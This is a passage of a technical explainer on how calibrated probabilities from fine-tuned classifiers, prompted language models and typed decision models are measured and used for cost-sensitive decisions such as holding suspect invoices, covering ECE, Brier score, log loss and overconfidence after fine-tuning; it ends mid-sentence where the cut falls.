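# Calibrated classifiers and prompted language models as decision makers

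## What is a decision task, and what makes a probability calibrated?

In a decision task, software picks one option from a list fixed in advance and then acts on the choice. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) gives three examples. A billing program can pay an invoice, hold it or reject it, a program that handles incidents decides how urgent each one is, and a virtual assistant chooses which of its many handlers should deal with a request. Because no person looks at the case before the program acts, the model must give the program one of the listed options and a number it can compare with a threshold.

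That number is usually called a probability, and three different kinds of model can now produce it. A team can train a small classifier on its own labelled cases, describe the case to a general language model in a prompt, or, since September 2026, buy access to a model that outputs only a set of probabilities over declared options. All three can return a value between 0 and 1, but that format doesn't show whether 0.05 means five in a hundred. That depends on how often the outcome actually occurs in cases given that value.

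Suppose a supplier with a long record sends an invoice for an ordinary amount but asks for payment to a new bank account. The invoice may be genuine or fraudulent, and a program can pay it or hold it for a clerk to check. "Hold" is an action the program can take, while "fraudulent" describes the invoice. If a team trains a model on its clerks' past decisions, the probability of "hold" is the chance that a clerk would have held this invoice, which already reflects the clerk's view of the risks. The probability of "fraudulent" concerns only the invoice, so the program still has to choose an action. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, draws a related distinction for language models, which produce probabilities over words, while professional decisions need probabilities over meaningful states, such as diagnoses. In most of what follows,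 the model estimates the chance of fraud, and ordinary code decides whether to pay or hold.

### Logits, softmax and two kinds of model

Assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes is called classification. A neural network does it by computing a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

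p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential in softmax makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. With logits of 2 for pay, 1 for hold and 0 for reject, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes them to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The options stay in the same order, but the confidence in pay is higher. Both sets of numbers are valid probabilities, and softmax can't show which set better matches how often each option is correct for the invoices.

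Where the logits come from depends on the model. An encoder, such as Google's BERT or Microsoft's DeBERTa, reads the whole text at once, so its representation of each word depends on the words on both sides. It condenses the text into a vector of several hundred numbers. A classification head, often a single layer with one column of weights per class, then turns the vector into one logit per class. This design is compact and fast, but Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the number and meaning of the classes are fixed in the weights. A company that wants to add "ask the supplier" to its list of options has to add a column and train the model again.

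Most language models behind chatbots are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. They also have logits and a softmax, but these cover their entire vocabulary of many thousands of tokens rather than just the options pay, hold and reject. If an option takes several tokens to write, its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities. Brom notes that the options' probabilities then add up to at most one, with the remainder on any other text, such as a different spelling, a polite preamble or a refusal to answer. Software that needs a distribution over the three options therefore has to reconstruct it.

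### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Let X be an invoice, let Y be 1 if it is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine, and let p(X) be the probability of fraud that the model returns. The model is calibrated if, for every value p it returns,

P(Y = 1 | p(X) = p) = p

If the model is calibrated, a fifth of the invoices to which it gave a 0.20 probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent, as do 5% of those at 0.05 and 90% of those at 0.90.

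Calibration describes groups of predictions, so the outcome for a single invoice can't show that a fraud probability of 0.20 was wrong. Brom gives the example of a model that routes a message with the answer "billing, 0.97". If the model is calibrated, about 97 in 100 such answers are right, but we can't conclude anything from the number about this particular message. A model can also be calibrated on one company's invoices and badly calibrated on another's, so calibration is a property of a model and a population of cases together.

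With more than two options, researchers often settle for a weaker property called top-label calibration, under which a share c of the top answers given with confidence c should be correct. Brom defines it this way, and Rafe and Das measure calibration error on the same quantity. It suits a program that either takes the top answer or passes the case on. For fraud it can mislead, even with two options. Suppose a model gives 100 invoices a fraud probability of 0.05, and 15 of them are fraudulent. It gives another 200 a probability of 0.95, and all of them are fraudulent. The top answer has a confidence of 0.95 in all 300 cases and is right in 285, or 95%. Top-label calibration is therefore perfect, even though 15% of the invoices given a fraud probability of 0.05 are fraudulent.

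Calibration, accuracy and discrimination are separate properties, and a model can have the first two without the third. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, and a model gives every invoice a fraud probability of 0.02. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the invoices it scores at 0.02 are fraudulent. It is also 98% accurate, because its top answer is always "genuine". But it is useless for finding fraud, because it gives every invoice the same score. Its AUROC, the probability that a random fraudulent invoice scores higher than a random genuine one (counting ties as half), is 0.5, the same as guessing.

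A second model assigns a fraud probability of 0.06 to every fraud and 0.01 to every genuine invoice. It separates the two completely, so its AUROC is 1. Its top answer is still always "genuine", so its accuracy is again 98%. But it is badly miscalibrated, because all of the invoices at 0.06 are frauds. A small correction fitted on labelled cases could repair this model, because its ranking is already correct, but could not help the first model.

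Real models are less extreme, but good calibration still doesn't guarantee good discrimination. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities over options, cites an evaluation of 80 models in which good calibration did not imply that a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. This is a slightly different kind of discrimination from the one in the invoice example, which separates frauds from genuine bills. Papers report AUROC for both, so a reader has to check which one is meant. The main measure of calibration error alone is the expected calibration error, while the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

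### From a probability to an action

Calibration would be a nicety if programs only ever took the most likely option. They need it because mistakes differ in price. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, here holding a genuine invoice, and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, paying a fraudulent one. Let correct actions cost nothing for now. If the true chance of fraud is p, then

- holding costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the hold is a mistake when the invoice is genuine;
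- paying costs p × C_FN on average, because the payment is a mistake when it is not.

Holding is the better choice, or an equally good one, when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN. Moving the terms in p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to hold when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the simple case of a result in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which also allows correct actions to have costs. Suppose a wrong hold costs 10, in clerks' time and an annoyed supplier, and a missed fraud costs 90. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.10, the probability at which both actions cost 9 on average. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 100 and 900 would give the same threshold.

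The program should therefore hold many invoices that are probably fine. Elkan gives a similar example from credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes cost the same. Learning algorithms that maximise accuracy have this threshold built in, and it remains a default in practice. Husain and Saha (2026) report in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that they have seen people use 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. With this default, the program would pay an invoice that had a 0.30 chance of fraud, at an average cost of 27, compared with 7 for holding it.

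The rule treats p as the true rate. Suppose a model gives 0.05 to a group of invoices of which 15% are fraudulent. Using the model's figure, the expected cost is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 for paying and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for holding, so the program pays. The true expected cost is 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 for paying and 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 for holding, so by following its rule the program loses an average of 5 per invoice, or 5,000 on a thousand invoices. With a single fixed threshold, miscalibration adds to costs only when it puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model gives 0.60 where the true rate is 0.70, the error is the same size but costs nothing, because the program holds the invoice either way.

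A gap like that can arise even when the original training had no defect. Elkan also shows how a correct probability should change when the share of positive cases changes and everything else stays the same. The formula amounts to multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones. If frauds rise from 2% of invoices to 6.4%, and frauds and genuine bills each look the same as before, a correct 0.05 becomes a correct 0.15, but a model given no new information still returns 0.05.

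The costs need as much care as the probability. The example treats a justified hold as free, but a clerk has to check every held invoice. If each hold costs 10, justified or not, the comparison is between 10 and 90p, and the threshold rises to 10/90, about 0.11. The change is small here, but the underlying mistake, measuring costs from different starting points, can be serious. Elkan finds it in a well-known German credit dataset, whose cost table assigns a bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good borrower and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

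Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase gains $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20, while approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 0.15, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 0.04. A calibrated probability can be compared with either threshold, so the model doesn't need retraining when the gains and losses change.

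The same principle applies when there are more than two possible actions. For each action, the decision maker multiplies the probability of each state by the loss from taking that action in that state, then adds up the results and chooses the action with the lowest total. Sharma and colleagues compare this policy with taking the top answer, and treat the difference in loss as the value of calibration. Many teams instead use labelled data to pick a threshold, which has its own problems.

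### Three ways to get the number

A team needs labelled examples of the task to fine-tune a classifier, but only a description of the task to use a prompted LLM or a typed decision model. The vendor of a typed decision model sells the probability itself as the product.

To build a fine-tuned classifier, the invoice team would gather past invoices with known outcomes, take a pretrained encoder, add a head with a column for each class, and train both on those cases. Rafe and Das describe this as a standard choice wherever labels exist. The probability comes directly from the softmax, and the training data come from the company itself, so they reflect its suppliers and the frauds it has encountered. There may be few frauds to learn from, since 5,000 invoices would include only about 100 at a rate of 2%. The list of options also stays fixed until the model is retrained.

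A prompted LLM gets the invoice, the options and perhaps the company's policy in plain words, so developers can change the options by editing a sentence. Getting a probability is harder because the model outputs text. Software can read the next-token probabilities of the option codes, or it can ask the model to write a probability in its reply. Some set-ups provide neither. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered in free text and so returned no probabilities to assess, while Qwen models scored label by label gave a probability for every class. Developers can also force a reply to match a schema, so that it always contains a valid option and a number in the right field, but, as Rafe and Das stress, this does not make the number a calibrated probability.

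A typed decision model takes the input and a question with declared options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The company TypeSafe AI introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, its founder, Almeida (2026), promises that "all answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" and contrasts this with language models, which he describes as overconfident and inconsistent when asked for an estimate. According to Saha and Husain, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI soon offered decision models too. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) points out that the idea of reading label probabilities from a language model is older. Earlier methods trained on a few labels to get these probabilities, whereas the new models return them through an API with no training by the user. Checking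 calibration still requires labels, because it means comparing probabilities with known outcomes. The experiments in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* did not fine-tune Jev, but they did use labels to calibrate its output and improve the wording of its questions.

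## How is calibration measured?

Suppose a team has 1,000 past invoices with known outcomes, 200 of them fraudulent (far more than a real company would see). Model A gives every invoice a fraud probability of 0.2. Model B gives 0.9 to 200 invoices, of which 160 are fraudulent, and 0.1 to the other 800, of which 40 are. Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B isn't, yet almost any team would prefer model B. Model A scores better on some common measures and model B on others, so readers need to know which measure produced a calibration figure.

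### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the calibration slope

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and plots one point per bin. The horizontal axis shows the mean stated probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of cases that turned out true. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and points below it mean that the probabilities are too high. Model A has one point, at (0.2, 0.2), which is on the diagonal. Model B has two, at (0.1, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.8), both below it. A point based on 800 invoices is more reliable than one based on eight, so *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) makes the area of each marker proportional to the number of answers in its bin.

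The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n cases, with mean stated probability p_b and observed frequency y_b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |p_b − y_b|

Model A has an ECE of 0, and Model B has an ECE of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. The most popular version of ECE uses 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), while Rafe and Das use ten bins with equal numbers of cases. Some papers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight, so two published ECE figures may not be comparable.

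ECE has no sign, so it can't tell a reader whether probabilities are too high or too low. The calibration slope helps with this. An evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. Model B has a slope of 0.99 and an intercept of −0.78, so its probabilities are spread about right, but it overstates the odds of fraud by a factor of roughly two. Model A has no slope because all its probabilities are the same.

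### The top answer or every class

With more than two options, an evaluator has to choose which probabilities to check. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnosis system that puts 50% on a benign tumour, 10% on an aggressive cancer and 40% on a long list of other conditions. Top-label calibration covers only the 50%, although the doctor may care most about the 10%. Their marginal calibration error therefore compares p_k(X), the probability of class k, with the true frequency of that class, for all K classes:

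marginal error² = Σ_k w_k × E[(p_k(X) − P(Y = k | p_k(X)))²]

The weights w_k set how much each class counts. Calibration of every class is a stricter requirement, but the average error can be misleadingly small when there are many classes. For example, a model that routes requests among 150 handlers, always assigns probability 0.9 to its top choice and is right 70% of the time has a top-label ECE of 0.20. If its choices and errors are spread evenly over the handlers, the average absolute gap per class is only about 0.003, because each handler has a probability near zero on almost every request. A program that monitors a rare class such as fraud needs the error for that class rather than either average.

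### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss compare each probability directly with its outcome, without any bins. With y_i equal to 1 if case i is positive and 0 otherwise,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Model A has a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50, and model B has 0.074 and 0.28. Lower is better for both measures, so B does better on each.

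Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition that *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses, if stating the true probability minimises the expected loss. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of fraud is α and the model states p, the expected score is

α(1 − p)² + (1 − α)p² = (p − α)² + α(1 − α)

which is lowest at p = α. The absolute error |p − y| looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is α + p(1 − 2α), so for any α below one half the best strategy is to state 0. ECE fails in a different way, since stating the base rate for every case, as model A does, is enough to bring it to zero.

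The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model puts the probability of fraud at 0.01 and the case is fraud, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log penalty, which has no upper limit, is 4.6. Rafe and Das note that Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, and if the correct option's probability is rounded to 0.00, the log loss is infinite unless the evaluator sets a floor. Brier scores can also be misread, because there is more than one version. The multi-class version that Rafe and Das use adds up the squared errors over all options, which doubles the score when there are two options, so Model B would score 0.148.

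### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. If y is the overall share of positives and the bins group cases with identical stated probabilities, then

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n)(p_b − y_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(y_b − y)² + y(1 − y)

The terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups are from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so no model can change it.

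| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.004 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.074 |

Model B loses 0.004 through miscalibration and gains 0.090 by separating the invoices into a group with 80% fraud and a group with 5%. If a wrong hold costs 10 and a missed fraud costs 30, the threshold for holding an invoice is 0.25. With model A, the program pays every invoice and misses 200 frauds, at a cost of 6,000. With model B, it wrongly holds 40 invoices and misses 40 frauds, at a cost of 1,600. Relabelling B's two values as 0.80 and 0.05 would remove the 0.004 loss.

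### How ECE misleads

Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 invoices a fraud probability of 0.02 and another 100 a probability of 0.08, and six invoices in the first group and four in the second are fraudulent. A single bin from 0 to 0.1 has a mean probability of 0.05 and a fraud rate of 0.05, so its gap is zero, although every probability is off by 0.04 and the riskier group has the lower score. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They tested this with 25,000 ImageNet images on a classifier whose confidence they had already recalibrated. The measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the actual error was at least twice that.

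The position of the bin edges also affects binned ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider two inputs, one always negative and one always positive, and a model that gives both a probability of one half. Its ECE is 0. If the negative input's probability is lowered slightly and the positive input's is raised by the same amount, the model improves, because it now ranks the two correctly, but its ECE rises to almost one half. Binned ECE for the changed model is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, and almost one half with an even number, because a bin edge at one half separates them.

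Small samples have the opposite effect and make ECE too high. ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, so chance deviations up and down add together instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 200 cases, in ten bins of 20 with a true rate near 0.8 in each, the frequency in a bin will typically miss 0.8 by about 0.07, so the model will show an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 cases it would show about 0.02. Roelofs and colleagues found the same effect in a million simulated samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidence scores. In their simulation of real miscalibration, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 labelled cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. (They averaged squared gaps and took the root, so the figures don't carry over exactly to ordinary ECE.) Many teams have a few hundred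 labelled cases, which is too few to tell a well-calibrated model from a moderately miscalibrated one.

Pooling can hide errors at any sample size. Suppose a model answers 500 questions on each of two tasks, always with a confidence of 0.8, and is right 70% of the time on one task and 90% on the other. The pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE on each task is 0.10. Large datasets also outweigh small ones in a pooled ECE. Deußer and colleagues report a pooled ECE of 0.028 for Jev over 22 datasets, one of which has an ECE of 0.279. Similarly, Gopalan and Hu note that a model can be calibrated over a whole population of patients and still be miscalibrated for those with a particular medical history.

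### Better estimates of calibration error

Some of these flaws have partial remedies. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width in the tests by Roelofs and colleagues. An evaluator can also subtract the part of the error that chance alone would produce. For the squared error, the debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues analyse replaces each bin's (p_b − y_b)² with

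(p_b − y_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b) / (n_b − 1)

The number of cases the debiased estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, not with the number itself. Because the estimator removes the upward bias, its result can fall slightly below zero, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Roelofs and colleagues propose a different estimator, which adds bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. It did better than the debiased estimator on miscalibrated models but worse on perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimator also affects which recalibration method looks best. Across ten image classifiers, standard ECE agreed with a more careful reference estimate on the best method in three cases, while the estimator with adaptive bins agreed in seven.

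A newer estimator has no bins at all. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by stated probability, multiply each case's error by that of its neighbour, and average:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

Neighbours have almost the same stated probability. If the model is calibrated there, their errors are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If the true rate is 0.1 higher than stated, both errors average 0.1 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error. Apart from sampling noise, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close as long as miscalibration doesn't vary sharply between nearby probabilities.

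Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable. When nearly every case has its own probability, each probability comes with only one outcome, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier theorem to state this limit precisely. If a model's outputs cover an interval around 0.5, then however large the sample, any estimator of the squared error will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution of the data.

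### Which measure tracks a decision maker's loss?

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Brier score, a proper score, is proportional to the expected loss from acting on a model's probabilities, averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. Log loss, also a proper score, averages the same quantity with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Critics in medicine object that no doctor would use most of those thresholds. Flores and colleagues agree and propose a clipped Brier score that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. When the threshold is known exactly, they recommend net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share of false positives, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, model B's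 net benefit is 0.147 and model A's is 0. Few researchers use these measures. In an automated review of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and proper scores were rare at all three.

All these scores mix calibration with discrimination. To isolate the cost of miscalibration, theorists use the calibration decision loss, or CDL. It is the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by taking the probabilities at face value, compared with the best possible response to them. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, cite its relation to ECE:

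ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

With an ECE of 0.06, the worst-case loss can therefore be anywhere from 0.0036 to 0.12. It is near the bottom of this range when the probabilities are spread out and all slightly too high, because only the few cases close to a threshold get the wrong action. It is near the top when many cases share one wrong value. For model B, the worst-case loss is between 0.04 and 0.08, and the invoice program with costs of 10 and 90 comes close to it. The program's threshold is 0.10, so it holds all 800 invoices to which model B gives a probability of 0.1, although only 5% of them are fraudulent. Holding each of these invoices costs 5 more on average than paying it would. The average loss across all 1,000 invoices is 4, or 0.044 if the costliest mistake counts as 1.

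Like ECE, the CDL can't be estimated from a finite sample. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that checks calibration over intervals of probability and can be estimated from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues object that its guarantee covers only decision makers who would correct the probabilities by a monotone adjustment. Their own measure, SCDL, assumes instead that the user rounds each probability to a grid before acting on it. This assumption lets SCDL bound the loss for every bounded decision task, with an estimation error that shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. Binned ECE can offer a similar guarantee, but making its estimate ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many cases, compared with somewhat over 100 times for SCDL. In Bairaktari and colleagues'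 experiments, SCDL followed the decision makers' losses even where the interval measure did not. SCDL suits a vendor who doesn't know what customers will do with a probability. A team with one program and known costs can instead add up what its mistakes cost on held-out cases.

### What a trustworthy report contains

A report on calibration should start with a proper score, next to the score a constant base-rate forecast would get on the same cases. A reader can't tell whether 0.074 is good without model A's 0.16 for comparison. A reliability diagram with the number of cases at each point then shows where the errors lie, especially whether they are near the threshold the program will use. If the report gives an ECE, it should state the number and type of bins and whether the ECE was computed for the top answer or for a particular class.

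Every reported calibration figure needs a confidence interval. Rafe and Das resample whole cases rather than single answers, because answers to several questions about one invoice aren't independent, and they refit any temperature or threshold in each resample. Resampling shows how much an estimate varies but doesn't remove its upward bias, so an interval around ordinary ECE can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval for the squared version of ECE. Results should also appear separately for each task, with the number of labelled cases, since a low ECE on 300 cases is compatible with an error of several percentage points.

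## Where do a fine-tuned classifier's probabilities come from?

When fine-tuning starts, the encoder is already pretrained, but the weights of the classification head are still random. From the encoder's vector h, the head computes the logit of class k as

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The resulting probabilities mean nothing at first. Training then runs through the labelled invoices in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one invoice the loss is

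L = −ln p_y

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its average over many cases is the log loss.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.665 for pay, 0.245 for hold and 0.090 for reject. If the clerk held the invoice, the loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, so the slopes are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. The training step changes the weights to move the logits against these slopes, which raises the logit for hold and lowers the others, mainly the one for pay. The slopes are also passed back through the head to adjust the encoder, so the vector h changes too. A full pass over the training data is an epoch, and teams usually run several.

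### Why log loss can produce true probabilities

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so if a model can't tell 1,000 invoices apart and 200 of them are fraudulent, it does best by giving each one a fraud probability of 0.2. Training settles there because the gradients cancel. At 0.2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.8 for each fraudulent invoice and 0.2 for each genuine one, so the two groups contribute −160 and 160.

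A classifier trained on log loss is usually expected to be calibrated because the true probabilities minimize expected log loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this reasoning requires a model flexible enough to represent those probabilities, and that a restricted model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Their counterexample has one input x, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for negative cases and from −1 to 3 for positive ones. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of a positive case is 0.5. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss climbs from about 0.19 to 0.81 over that range.

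A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities alone would lower its expected loss. This is a weaker condition than being close to the best possible model. A deep network plausibly comes close to meeting it. A few extra layers could carry out any simple correction of the network's outputs, so training should already have found a correction that helps.

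But the condition concerns the loss on new cases, whereas training lowers the loss on the training cases. The two losses are nearly the same for a large language model trained in about one pass over a huge body of text. They can diverge when a classifier is trained in several passes over a few thousand labelled invoices.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

A large network can separate the 200 frauds from the 800 genuine invoices by memorising incidental details, such as an invoice number or an odd turn of phrase. The frauds then no longer push up the same probability that the genuine invoices push down, so nothing holds it at 0.2. Once the model classifies every training case correctly, training can still lower the loss by making all the logits larger in magnitude.

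With two classes, the loss on a case where the correct logit leads by m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero. Now suppose the model is right on 90% of new invoices, and that the chosen class always leads by the same margin:

| Lead of the chosen class | Stated confidence | Accuracy on new cases | Loss on correctly classified training cases | Average loss on new cases |
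|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 90% | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 90% | 0.018 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 90% | 0.0003 | 0.80 |

Every doubling lowers the training loss, but on new cases it changes no answers and makes the probabilities worse. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes how cross-entropy keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the classification error has reached zero. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) links this to growth in the size of the network's weights.

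In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this no longer held for the much larger networks of their day. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049 and a 110-layer one had 0.165. Networks for text were also miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.080 on newsgroup posts.

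In the later part of one of Guo and colleagues' training runs on CIFAR-100, the log loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting only in its probabilities, so a team that watched accuracy alone would not have noticed. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training). It improved with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that any of these factors caused the change in calibration.

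Model size can't fully explain overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows in theory that plain logistic regression is also overconfident, in proportion to the number of input features divided by the number of training examples.

### Does pretraining help?

The networks in Guo and colleagues' text experiments had no large-scale pretraining. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a story is most plausible. On test data similar to the training data, their ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027. Both models were more accurate than older networks with far fewer parameters, and on two of the three tasks they were also better calibrated. RoBERTa,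 which was pretrained more thoroughly, had the lower ECE on all three tasks.

On data from other sources, the ECE rose to between 0.036 and 0.126. It was highest on a set of story continuations written to mislead models, where BERT chose correctly only 34% of the time. BERT's confidence fell on this set, but not enough to match its accuracy.

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. They compared BERT with a small convolutional network on posts from 15 newsgroups. BERT raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4% but also raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.095. They attribute the higher ECE to the combination of a very large model and few labelled examples. This may well explain why the two papers' results differ, since the sentence-pair task alone has over half a million labelled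 examples and the full newsgroup collection has fewer than 20,000 posts.

Papers still disagree about how well calibrated fine-tuned classifiers are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls BERT-type models moderately well calibrated without correction, while *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) describes them as often overconfident. Calibration can be poor in individual cases. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), an encoder estimates whether an AI agent has correctly answered a question about a medical database. It gave 44% of the answers a score of 0.9 or more, but only 71% of those were right.

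Later work found the same problem in fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and Llama3-8B. In all three, the ECE reached its minimum early and then climbed while accuracy barely improved. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), when Llama3-8B was trained on questions about things it already knew, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the questions covered things it didn't know. This fits the arithmetic above, because once a model answers a question correctly, it can lower the loss on that question only by becoming more confident.

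### Good decisions with poor probabilities

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, tested how much this matters when there are few labelled examples. They used two instruction-tuned decoders, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), on five tasks: film reviews (2 classes), news articles (4), encyclopedia entries (14), newsgroup posts (20) and customers' questions to a bank (77). The model computes the probability of each class name as its reply, without a new classification head, and the software rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

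The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. This already limits overfitting, and full fine-tuning did no better. The training sets ranged from 32 to 512 examples for the tasks with two or four classes, and from 154 to 2,464 for the banking task. Each result is the median over five or nine random draws of the training examples.

Estienne and colleagues divide both the error rate and the log loss by the score of a system that knows only how common each class is, so a value of 1 means that reading the text added nothing. Without any adaptation, Llama's relative error was below 1 on all five tasks, so its choices contained some information. But its probabilities were worse than the base rates on four of the tasks, where its relative log loss was above 1, reaching 2.24 on the banking questions.

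Fine-tuning until the training loss stopped falling improved the choices much more than the probabilities. With 32 labelled film reviews, Llama's relative error fell from 0.54 to 0.18, but its relative log loss was 1.00, the same as if it had given constant probabilities for every review. A program that needed only the top answer would still have gained a lot from the fine-tuning.

The obvious remedy is recalibration, and here temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, was enough. The difficulty is where to get the data. On its own training examples the fine-tuned model already looks calibrated, so a correction fitted there changes nothing. Setting some examples aside leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues get round this with a three-stage procedure:

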